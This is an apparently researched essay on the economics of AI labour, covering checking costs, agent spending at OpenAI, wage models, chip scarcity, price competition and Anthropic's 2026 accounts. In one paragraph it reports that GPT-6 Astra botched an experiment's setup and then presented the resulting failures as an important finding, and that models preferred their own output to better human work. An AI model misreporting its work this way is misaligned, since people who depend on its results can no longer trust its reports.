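Prices for real work may not fall as fast. Epoch AI cautioned in February that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle in other uses. There may also be a size below which a model can't work well as an agent, however developers train it. Compute shortages could also keep prices up. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

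METR's review of ways to measure AI ability cites research that found the best available performance keeps getting more expensive, even as any fixed level of performance becomes much cheaper. Customers pay less per token for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 than they did for Fable 5.1. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the price as $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. But *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which the model produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model. It took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task.

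Long tasks can cost far more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. One attempt at one of its largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months. If this one took an engineer four 40-hour weeks at $120 an hour, the work would cost $19,200, giving the attempt a cost ratio of about 14%. That can be a bargain, but only for a buyer who needs the program. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't valuable enough to justify paying for Fable 5.2.

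If the first AGI-level system cost too much for most jobs, and its price then fell as fast as the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen, it would remain too expensive for those jobs for a year or two.

### The cost of an accepted result

A buyer has to pay for every attempt, including those that aren't good enough to use. Erol and colleagues (2025) divide the cost of one attempt by its chance of success, a measure the METR review describes. If an attempt costs $3 and succeeds half the time, a success costs $6 on average.

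This assumes that the buyer can recognise a success for free. If a person has to check every attempt, the formula becomes:

cost of an accepted result = (running cost + checking cost) / success rate

Suppose an agent attempts an hour's worth of human work for $3, and someone paid $100 an hour spends 12 minutes checking it, which costs $20. If half the attempts succeed, each accepted result costs an average of ($3 + $20) / 0.5 = $46, of which $6 is for computing and $40 is for checking. That is less than half the $100 a person would charge, but about 15 times the $3 computing cost of a single attempt.

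| Running cost | Checking cost | Success rate | Cost of an accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $20 | 50% | $46 |
| $0.30 | $20 | 50% | $40.60 |
| $3 | $2 | 50% | $10 |
| $3 | $20 | 90% | $25.56 |
| $3 | $20 | 15.8% | $146 |

Cutting the running cost by 90% saves the buyer $5.40, while cutting the checking cost by 90% saves $36. Agents should therefore be cheapest to use where software can test their results. Elsewhere, the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of computing will save the buyer little unless agents also become more reliable or easier to check.

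The success rate in the last row comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects such as architecture, animation and web applications. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark was released. If each attempt and its check together cost $23, an agent has to succeed more than 23% of the time to be cheaper than a person who charges $100. Fable 5 would therefore cost more than the person on these projects, unless the buyer could tell in advance which ones it would get right.

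The formula also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, but an agent that has misunderstood a task may misunderstand it again. A cautious buyer might let the agent try once and give every failure to a person. The average cost would then be $23 for the attempt and the check plus half of $100, or $73. GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from many occupations, uses similar measures. According to the METR review, they combine how often a model's work is good enough with the cost of producing it, having an expert review it and having a person redo it.

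Comparisons that leave out the cost of checking agents' work can greatly overstate the savings. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that people cost an average of $24.79 per task, while two agents cost $0.94 and $2.39, or about 4% and 10% as much. These ratios are in line with Woodruff's 3%. But suppose that half of the agents' attempts were acceptable and that checking each attempt took a fifth of the paid time a person needs to do the task, or $4.96. An accepted result would then cost $11.80 from the cheaper agent and $14.70 from the other, so the buyer would save about 40 to 50% rather than 90% or more.

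Epoch AI has tested agents on tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. It grades the results against the standard it sets for employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered newer models in November and found that Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

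A score of 82% means that the work met most of the requirements and a person still had to find and correct the rest. The success rate is the share of attempts that are acceptable without correction. If no attempt is, the success rate is zero, whatever the score, and more attempts won't produce a usable result. The buyer then has to pay for the run, the check and the repairs. If the check and the repairs take half an hour of a $100-an-hour employee's time, the work costs $53, of which $50 is for the employee.

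Some mistakes are also hard to spot. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. To catch that, a reviewer would have to check the experiment's setup as well as its conclusions. Using another model as the reviewer would be cheaper, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

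Savings can come quickly once a model reaches the standard. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. When an agent is reliable enough that nobody has to check each result, the cost of an accepted result falls from roughly $46 towards the $3 of computing. A modest gain in reliability could therefore save a buyer much more than a large fall in chip prices.

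### What OpenAI spends on agents for its researchers

*Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) and other outlets covered this use in September, and some commentators put the heaviest users at about $2.5 million a year each. OpenAI's paper gives only daily amounts. At $7,000 a day, the yearly total is about $2.6 million over 365 days, or $1.75 million over 250 working days.

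Both totals assume that a very recent level of use would last all year. According to Willison's description of OpenAI's chart, the median researcher's spending was close to zero in February, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day by late August. Both totals also use the API prices that OpenAI charges outside customers, so they probably overstate what the computing cost OpenAI to provide. But if OpenAI could have sold the same capacity to customers, API prices are a fair measure of the revenue it gave up.

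OpenAI's figures also give a rough estimate of what an agent costs to run for an hour. If a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and another 40% used at least $600, the average was at least $940. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours, for each day of human labour. If the two measures cover the same people and days, an agent cost at least $38 an hour to run. Fable 5.2's benchmark cost of $26.54 for 45 minutes is similar, at about $35 an hour. These are prices for an hour of running time, in which an agent may do several hours of human work or nothing useful. To match Woodruff's $3.60, an agent costing $38 an hour would have to do more than ten hours of human work in every hour it ran.

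METR assumed that a junior AI researcher costs $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. Per day, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost about half as much as that junior researcher, and the heaviest users' agents cost almost six times as much as the junior researcher. OpenAI was evidently willing to spend more on some researchers' agents than it would cost to hire another person.

This spending came on top of the researchers' salaries. People still chose what to work on, and in the six months before the report they had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The researchers weren't spending their own money, so some of the use may have been wasteful. OpenAI also has unusual reasons to spend generously, because faster research could give it a better model to sell and it wants to learn how to automate research.

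A buyer may pay for agents without expecting them to cost less than people. A company that can't hire enough good researchers, or that gains a great deal from getting results a month sooner, might pay $7,000 a day for help that wouldn't be worth that much in an ordinary office.

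## What AI work would sell for as its supply grows

The opening example assumed that buyers would keep paying $100 an hour for a copy's work, however many copies there were. That price depends on skilled people being scarce. A wage roughly reflects what one more worker is worth to an employer, given how many workers there already are. It is a poor guide to what the billionth extra worker would be worth, so multiplying today's wage by a billion copies is a mistake.

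### Where profit peaks

Suppose the 500,000 members of some profession sell a billion hours of work a year at $100 an hour. A single developer then replaces them all with copies of its AI that each cost $3 an hour to run. To sell more than a billion hours, the developer has to lower the price to attract buyers who didn't think the work was worth $100.

| Hours sold per year | Price per hour | Revenue | Running cost | Profit |
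|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $100 | $100 billion | $3 billion | $97 billion |
| 2 billion | $80 | $160 billion | $6 billion | $154 billion |
| 4 billion | $55 | $220 billion | $12 billion | $208 billion |
| 8 billion | $30 | $240 billion | $24 billion | $216 billion |
| 16 billion | $12 | $192 billion | $48 billion | $144 billion |
| 32 billion | $3 | $96 billion | $96 billion | $0 |

Of these quantities, 8 billion hours is the most profitable, which takes about 900,000 copies working around the clock. Doubling output from 4 to 8 billion hours adds $120 billion in new sales, but the developer loses $100 billion because the price falls on the hours it was already selling, and the extra copies cost $12 billion to run. Profit rises by only $8 billion, and doubling output again would reduce it by $72 billion. At 32 billion hours, profit would be zero, not the $3.1 trillion found by multiplying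 those hours by the original profit of $97 an hour.

A developer with close rivals couldn't hold the price at $30, because each of them would gain by undercutting the others. But buyers might find new uses for the work. If they wanted three times as many hours at every price, a developer without close rivals could sell 24 billion hours at $30 and make a profit of $648 billion.

The table covers only one profession. Copies of an AGI-level system could move to other work when the price fell, so the price of their labour in general should fall more slowly. Epoch AI analyses this with a standard formula for an economy's output:

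Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more unit of labour adds. Because a is less than 1, that amount shrinks as L grows. If a is two-thirds and nothing else changes, doubling the supply of labour cuts the wage by 21%. Multiplying the supply by 32 cuts a $100 wage to about $31, compared with $3 in the table, but total spending on labour still rises tenfold.

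Capital would eventually grow too, but it might grow more slowly than the number of AI copies. Epoch AI points out that doubling the American railway network would be a huge task, while the world's supply of compute doubles routinely. If capital did keep pace, wages wouldn't fall until land, energy or some other resource ran short. Better technology could also raise wages for many years. Even so, Epoch AI's essay gives a chance of about one in three that human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and about two in three within 100.

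### Labour and a product at once

Steven Byrnes's two economic rules, that labour keeps its value and that manufactured goods get cheaper, give opposite forecasts for AGI. A town that suddenly received a trillion hammers would have to throw nearly all of them away, because there are only so many nails. Copies of an AGI, unlike hammers, could look for new things to do and start companies to do them. But AGI would also consist of chips, electricity and perhaps robots, all of which people can produce more of.

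With ordinary goods, this conflict resolves itself. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would be expensive until manufacturers built more factories, and then the price would return to roughly its old level. Byrnes argues that the price of AGI would never settle this way, because supply and demand would both keep growing. As long as a copy's work is worth more than the chips it runs on, someone will build more chips, and the additional copies will create more uses for copies.

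If new uses for AI appear faster than new chips, buyers bid up the price of chips until it reflects the value of the work the chips can do, and AI work sells for something like a skilled wage. If chip production grows faster than new uses, chips sell for little more than they cost to make. AI work then sells for little more than the cost of the chips and electricity it uses, and people who do the same work have to match that price. Byrnes expects AI work to end up cheap, but thinks this conclusion needs an argument about how quickly new uses appear compared with new chips.

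If both rules hold, the economy would more than double every year. That contradicts a third rule, also based on a long record, that economies grow far more slowly. Byrnes calls this a trilemma because at least one of the three rules has to fail, and he would give up the one about growth.

### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out where such an economy would eventually settle. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that AGI can do every kind of work, including physical work, given enough compute. He also assumes the supply of compute grows without limit.

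Restrepo's model divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and accessory (the latter is the term in his first draft). If the amount of bottleneck work doesn't increase, either output stops growing or the price of that work rises to exorbitant levels. Likely examples are producing energy, moving goods and doing science. The amount of accessory work can stay the same while the economy grows. Accessory work may include hospitality, the arts and, he suggests, academic economics.

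Compute eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. If only people produced energy, for example, the supply of energy would stay fixed while everything else grew. Energy would become so valuable that it would pay to move compute into producing it. From then on, people and chips are interchangeable. A worker whose job would take two chips adds as much to the economy as two chips do. Leaving aside accessory work that only people do, the result is:

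output = value of one chip's work × (number of chips + chips needed to replace all workers)

Suppose there are 100 million workers, replacing each would take two chips, and each chip does $20 worth of work an hour. With a billion chips, the economy produces $24 billion an hour. Each worker earns $40 an hour, the value of what two chips would produce, and workers receive 17% of all income. With ten billion chips, the economy produces $204 billion an hour. Workers still earn $40 an hour, but their share falls to 2%. People who do accessory work earn less than the compute cost of replacing them, because otherwise replacing them would be profitable.

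The $20 figure matters most for the argument about profit. In Restrepo's model, the value of a chip's work settles at a level above zero, so ten times as many chips produce ten times as much value. This is about as favourable to the second premise as a model could be. The result holds only if doubling both compute and labour doubles output, which wouldn't happen if land or energy ran short. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both, while Epoch AI is pessimistic about wages because it thinks some resources can't grow forever. The model also takes the growth of compute as given, so it gives the value of a chip's work but not the chip's cost or its owner's profit.

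The route to this end point depends on whether chips or software are the main constraint. If chips are scarce when AGI arrives, each chip's work is worth much more than $20 at first, and its value falls as chips accumulate. Companies first automate the jobs in each field that need the least computation. If chips are plentiful and companies are waiting for software, they automate each job as soon as software can do it, and wages for that job can drop suddenly.

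### When physical work stays human

Tasks that people find effortless, such as picking up a cup, can need far more computation than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's economy. In its numerical example, output is the square root of the product of cognitive and physical work, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of cognitive work. With compute growing by about 22% a year, machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, but doing all the physical work takes another 80. Until then, physical workers receive half of all income.

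During those 80 years, AI work gets cheaper as it becomes more plentiful. If cognitive work quadruples while physical work stays the same, output only doubles, so each hour of cognitive work is worth half as much. The sellers' total revenue still doubles, but they have to run four times as many copies. An AGI-level system can't do physical work by definition, so its developer would face an economy more like Bara's than Restrepo's until good robots arrived.

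Bara's dates aren't forecasts. The example starts with 10²² operations a year, which is closer to what the world's AI chips can do in a second. Compute has also been growing much faster than the example's 22% a year. If compute tripled every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, machines in the example could do all the physical work after about 17 years. But if some essential physical task could never be automated, people would keep a share of income permanently.

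### How many workers the world's chips could replace

When AGI-level systems first appear, there may be too few chips for their work to become cheap. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimated how much work the existing chips could do if models were capable of all knowledge work. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use had replaced 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 per hour. Amazon's cloud service charged about twice that for an hour on an H100, so an hour of expert work seemed to take half an hour of chip time. At the end of 2024, the world had the equivalent of about 4 million H100s, which could have supplied 8 million hours of expert work every hour if they had done nothing else.

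caseymilkweed compared this with a billion knowledge workers and concluded that the chips could add about 1% to the workforce. The comparison understates what chips can do, because people don't work around the clock. A billion people who each work 2,000 hours a year supply an average of 228 million hours of work every hour. The chips' 8 million would be 3.5% of that.

About 20.2 million H100-equivalents were in operation by 31 March 2026, according to Epoch AI. An H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of one H100 chip. If an hour of work takes half an hour of chip time, this stock could do about 40 million hours of work every hour, or 18% of the world's knowledge work.

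The result depends heavily on how much chip time an hour of work takes. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compared the number of tokens OpenAI's models produced in a day with the number needed for a day of human work. It used two conversions, one based on how fast people think and the other on how many tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks. Its central estimate was that 480,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of 7 million people on eight-hour days, which works out to about 0.2 hours of chip time per hour of work. Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power implies 3.3 hours if chips run at 30% of their full speed.

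| Stock of H100-equivalents | Chip hours per hour of work | Hours of work supplied every hour | Share of world knowledge work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million (late 2024) | 0.5 | 8 million | 3.5% |
| 20.2 million (March 2026) | 0.2 | 101 million | 44% |
| 20.2 million (March 2026) | 0.5 | 40 million | 18% |
| 20.2 million (March 2026) | 3.3 | 6 million | 3% |

Epoch AI's range of uncertainty was much wider than the table shows, from 400,000 workers to 300 million. At the top of that range, the chips operating in March 2026 could have done all the world's knowledge work about 18 times over, and scarcity wouldn't have kept the price up at all. The table also assumes that every AI chip in the world does this work, but many are used to train models or to select the posts people see on social media. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI, probably the largest user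 among AI developers, at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Only about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to running models for customers.

If an AGI-level system appeared when chips could add 18% to the supply of knowledge work, and the price of that work followed the wage formula above, it would fall only from $100 to about $95. Employers would choose a copy at $90 over a person at $95 until no chips were left, so the copy's work would sell for nearly a human wage. If half an hour of chip time could produce work worth $95, users would pay up to $190 for an hour on a chip that once rented for $3, and the developer might have to hand most of the money to the chip's owner.

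If the number of chips then tripled every year and nothing else changed, the price would be about $87 after one year, $73 after two and $56 after three. It would fall faster if developers also got more work out of each chip. caseymilkweed expected running costs to keep falling at least tenfold a year, which would take the share of knowledge workers that chips could replace from 1% in 2025 to 100% in 2027. The high price could therefore last several years or hardly any time, depending mostly on how fast the software improves.

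Chips were already scarce in 2026. The price of renting one rose by about 30% in the early months of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimated from rough proxies that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. In November, Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) still described demand for chips as exceeding supply. Meanwhile, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year. Rents can rise while that price falls, because a chip that does ten times as much work can rent for more and still do each piece of work for less. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models while everyday users switch to smaller ones.

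Yet scarcity hasn't brought the price of AI work close to human wages. Woodruff found that agents typically did METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would charge. The rent on a chip depends on the least valuable work that still gets a chip, and there isn't yet enough $100-an-hour work that AI can do reliably to keep 20 million chips busy. An AGI-level system would change that, because nearly any skilled job done at a computer would then compete for the same chips.

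### Whether enough valuable work would appear

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that labour in general doesn't lose its value as its supply grows, the way a single skill does. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic as the human computers they replaced, but that arithmetic isn't worth billions of times those people's wages, because the world didn't also get more of the other inputs to production. When a country's population doubles, it gets more of every skill at once, and its output at least doubles once it has had time to build the extra tools and buildings. Japan has a much larger economy than Singapore mostly because it has many more people doing similar things.

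The comparison works only if AI can supply all the skills that a larger population would. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, defines AGI as able to do everything people can do, with robots for physical tasks. By that definition, AGI hasn't arrived if a task that only people can do still holds up production. The definition is consistent, but the seller of an AGI-level system limited to computer work would still face such bottlenecks. A thousand copies could design a thousand power stations while builders had time to construct only one, and the other 999 designs would be worth little.

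Shulman expects robots to remove this limit, and he doesn't think a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in construction is absurd. The world once had about 10 million people with stone axes, and it now has 8 billion people with vastly more possessions. Cities such as San Francisco restrict building so tightly that homes sell for several times what they cost to build, but China and Dubai have put up whole cities quickly. He expects more places to allow rapid building as the rewards grow. However, the growth from stone axes to modern industry took many thousands of years, and a developer deciding whether to deploy this year needs customers who can use the work soon.

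Research is the most promising use for additional copies, because a discovery can be worth far more than the researcher's time. Shulman expects the supply of outstanding AI researchers to grow from about 10,000 to 10 million or more, because they already earn so much. But researchers also need to run experiments, which made up most of the agents' costs in METR's NanoGPT contest. A thousand times as many researchers with the same number of chips would spend much of their time waiting. In the version of Restrepo's model that includes science, research uses some of the compute and makes the rest more productive. If the model's parameter for how quickly ideas become harder to find is 2, output grows 1.5 times as fast as compute. That would help support the price of AI work, but growth would still depend on how quickly people could add chips.

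Even useful technology can take decades to spread. Cunningham responds with an example in which an economy's potential output doubles every year, but the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year. After two years, potential output has quadrupled, but actual output is only about 14% higher. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and actual output has nearly tripled. Slow adoption delays the boom in this example but doesn't prevent it, and a developer counting on the boom to pay for its chips would have to survive the delay. Cunningham also expects regulation to hold output back, but thinks growth on this scale would give people a very strong incentive to evade the rules or move elsewhere.

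Cunningham used to doubt that remote labour was worth much. Companies can already hire remote workers cheaply from almost anywhere, yet they outsource only a small part of their work. If they don't want more of this labour at today's low prices, making it nearly free might not change much. Cunningham now attributes the low demand to the quality of that labour, since many well-paid people do their jobs entirely online. An AGI-level system would compete with these well-paid workers. But a business may trust them because they know the company and its customers, and a new copy of the system would have to learn the same things before its work was worth as much.

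Some buyers may prefer human workers. Nannies are a common example, which Shulman disputes because a robot could look after a child day and night, draw on experience with millions of other children and never lose its temper. Restrepo similarly argues that a machine therapist could be good enough to make up for the missing human touch, but adds that it might need too much compute to be practical. Cunningham notes that for 200 years people have replaced local musicians with recordings and local furniture makers with catalogues. He adds that a preference for human services would affect how much income goes to workers, but would not stop the output of everything else from doubling. But for someone selling AI work, the division of income matters as much as the output. If machine-made goods became almost free and people spent most of their money on services from other people, AI could produce nearly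 everything while its sellers collected only a small part of what buyers spent.

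## Who would keep the profit

In the opening example, the developer kept the whole surplus of $97 an hour. It could keep it all only because nobody else offered the buyer the same work for less and because chips stayed cheap. If either condition changes, the premise that the developer keeps a large part of the surplus fails.

### Two equal developers

Suppose two developers have equally good systems. Each spent $10 billion on training, each pays $3 an hour to run a copy, and neither is short of chips. Both charge $30 an hour. At that price, buyers in the earlier single-profession example want 8 billion hours a year, which the two developers split evenly. Each makes $108 billion a year before paying for training.

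If one developer cuts its price to $29 an hour, it sells all 8 billion hours and makes $208 billion after running costs, while its rival makes nothing. The rival would then do better to charge $28. Each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price reaches $3, the cost of running the AI for an hour. At that price, buyers get 32 billion hours of work, but the developers make nothing on them, and each has lost the $10 billion it spent on training.

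The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described this kind of price war in 1883. Real companies may avoid it if each expects its rivals to match any price cut within days, because the cut would then bring extra sales only briefly, while the lower price would last. That restraint gets harder to maintain as more companies enter the market.

The price can even fall below $3, because a developer with a long contract owes rent on its chips whether or not it uses them. If leaving a chip idle would save only 20 cents an hour, selling an hour of work for $1 is better than selling nothing. A developer could then run as many copies as its chips can hold and still not cover the cost of the chips, let alone the cost of training.

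### What keeps the price above the running cost

A developer can charge more if its system is better than its rival's. Suppose the earlier customer, who paid $46 for each accepted result, was using the rival's system, with $3 attempts, $20 checks and a 50% success rate. A system that succeeds 90% of the time would be worth up to $21.40 per attempt to that customer, because ($21.40 + $20) / 0.9 is also $46. Its developer could therefore earn up to $18.40 per attempt above its running cost. That margin disappears once the rival's system also succeeds 90% of the time.

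Customers seem to react to differences in quality. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links the slowdown to a period when the company's models were less useful in practice relative to its rivals', though he also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

Limited compute also prevents a price war. If each developer in the example had chips for only 4 billion hours a year, one that cut its price to $29 would attract customers it couldn't serve, so the price would stay at about $30. If each had chips for 8 billion hours, they would have to charge about $12 to sell all 16 billion. A shortage of chips therefore keeps the price of AI work high, but it also lets the owners of the chips charge more for them.

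Customers may also stay because switching is expensive. If a company buys 100,000 hours of work a year and would have to spend $1 million on adapting its software and retraining its staff, it wouldn't recover that money in the first year unless the new supplier charged at least $10 an hour less. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) argues that leads on benchmarks fade within six to 12 months, while switching costs last.

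Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The company has been offering discounts to customers that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. The research firm Sacra reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This reflects how fast they adopted AI, not how hard they would find it to leave. Sacra also reports that the five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue, which gives them some bargaining power.

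So far, there has been some pressure on prices but no price war. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That was about 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Some of the toughest competition comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with enough chips can run them. A company that rents out such a model doesn't have to recover the cost of training it, so it can charge little more than the running cost. A developer whose best model is six months ahead of the open-weight ones has about that long to earn back what it spent. If it charged $18.40 an hour more than the running cost, it would have to sell about 540 million hours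 of the model's work to recover $10 billion, which is equivalent to running 124,000 copies around the clock for the six months.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what such a lead earns. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, leaving $13.9 billion. Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of revenue came from models no more than six months old. If that share also applied to the first half of the year, and new models were as profitable to serve as old ones, about $11 billion of the $13.9 billion came from models that a rival six months behind couldn't yet match.

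The lead was probably worth less than $11 billion, because many customers switch to a new model when it becomes available but would have kept paying for the old one. If Anthropic could have kept half of that $11 billion without a lead, the lead was worth about $5.5 billion. At the third quarter's level of sales, six months of the same lead would be worth between $12 billion and $23 billion.

Keeping the lead is also expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company's total compute bill for the first half of the year. If the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers was all compute, about $6.5 billion went on training and other research. The money Anthropic earned from its lead covered that research on the higher estimate but not on the lower one, and the company has to pay again for each new model.

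### Nordhaus's estimate

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on capital, because a company could have earned the normal return without inventing anything. From data on productivity and profits in American business outside farming, he estimated that innovators initially kept about 7% of the benefit. He judged that these profits then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up.

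Suppose an innovation saves the economy $100 a year forever. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, and 20% less each year after that. At a discount rate of 9% a year, these profits are worth about $26 today and the whole saving about $1,210, so the innovator's share is 2.2%.

The developer of an AGI-level system might keep more than that. Nordhaus's figure is an average that includes ideas anyone could copy for almost nothing, but a rival AGI developer would need billions of dollars' worth of chips. The developer could also use the system itself instead of selling its labour, as the first company in Karnofsky's scenario does. If copies of the system discovered a drug, the developer could patent it and charge for the drug rather than for the hours of research. The developer's lead might also grow if the system sped up its own research. Mowshowitz describes that as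 the core of Anthropic's business plan, and writes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

But leads in AI have faded much faster than 20% a year. If the innovator's profits halved every six months, the same calculation would give a share of about 0.75%. At that rate, a developer would have to keep about 20% of the benefit in the first year to end up with Nordhaus's 2.2%. A company that kept producing the best model could avoid this decline by starting again with each new model, but it would have to pay for the research each time.

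Even a small share of the surplus could be a great deal of money. Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers generate more than $40 trillion in value a year, though Lorica (2026) warns in *Anthropic's IPO* that this is not the same as the revenue available to AI companies. If AGI-level systems created another $40 trillion a year in value, Nordhaus's 2.2% share would be $880 billion a year in profit. His estimate is therefore a good reason to doubt that developers would keep most of the surplus, but only weak evidence that the profit would be too small to motivate them.

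### Chip makers, cloud owners and customers

A scarcity rent is the income above production cost that the owner of a scarce input earns because others bid for it. Suppose a chip costs its owner $1 an hour, including the purchase price, the building and the electricity. It rents for $3 an hour, and an hour of its work sells for $50. If a shortage pushes the rental price up to nearly $50, the owner's income above cost rises from $2 an hour to nearly $49.

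The cloud company that owns the chip may not keep the $49 either. The chipmaker can charge it more when it needs more chips. The chipmaker may in turn have to pay more to its memory suppliers or to the factory that produces the chips. The largest rents go to whichever of these companies is hardest to replace, and last until someone adds enough capacity. If several developers have equally good models but all need the same scarce chips, most of the surplus from selling AI work could go to companies that don't develop models at all.

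A developer can protect itself against rising chip rents by renting years ahead at a fixed price. If rents rise, it keeps the gain until the contract ends. Anthropic hadn't reserved enough, and in the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments. According to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), this compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. The filing doesn't give the premium, but if the short-term chips cost twice as much for the same capacity, Anthropic paid an extra $2.5 billion that quarter.

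Customers may already be getting the largest share of the surplus. At 3% of the human price, Woodruff's typical figure, the customer pays $3 for a $100 task and saves $97. If running costs take up 15% of the price, as they did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the task costs 45 cents to run and the developer keeps $2.55. That is about 2.6% of the surplus, before training costs.

This is surprisingly close to Nordhaus's figure, but the match is partly luck, because Woodruff's prices come from several developers and customers also have to pay for failed attempts and checking. In the earlier example, an accepted result costs the customer $46. Of that, $40 pays for checking, $0.90 covers running the model twice, and the developer keeps $5.10. The customer still saves $54, so the developer gets about 9% of their combined gain.

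### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public, and added its third-quarter results on November 2. The amended filing gives third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, compared with $16.8 billion in earlier press reports. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports compute costs of $9.863 billion for the same quarter. The first-quarter figures below are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter totals.

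| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute costs | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | $1.67 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $0.97 billion profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | $0.57 billion loss |

According to Lorica, Anthropic took in only about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in about $2. The compute costs include training as well as serving customers, so sales grew much faster than the company's total spending on compute.

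The third quarter was less favourable. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion, so about 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue went on extra compute. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on its short-term compute and on $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. If the short-term compute had cost half as much, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion.

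Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the donation charges and the shares it gives employees as pay. This was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. Leaving out the donations makes it easier to see how the business of selling AI is doing, but leaving out share pay omits a real, recurring cost to the other shareholders. Skilled researchers are scarce too, and some of the profit goes to them as shares.

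Anthropic's net losses were far larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half of the year and $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Most of these losses came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it had promised to the lenders, and it had to record that increase as a loss even though it didn't pay the money to anyone. Tully calculates that in the first half of the year the company took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent on operations and equipment. The operating results are therefore a much better guide to whether its AI business makes money.

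### What the 85% margin measures

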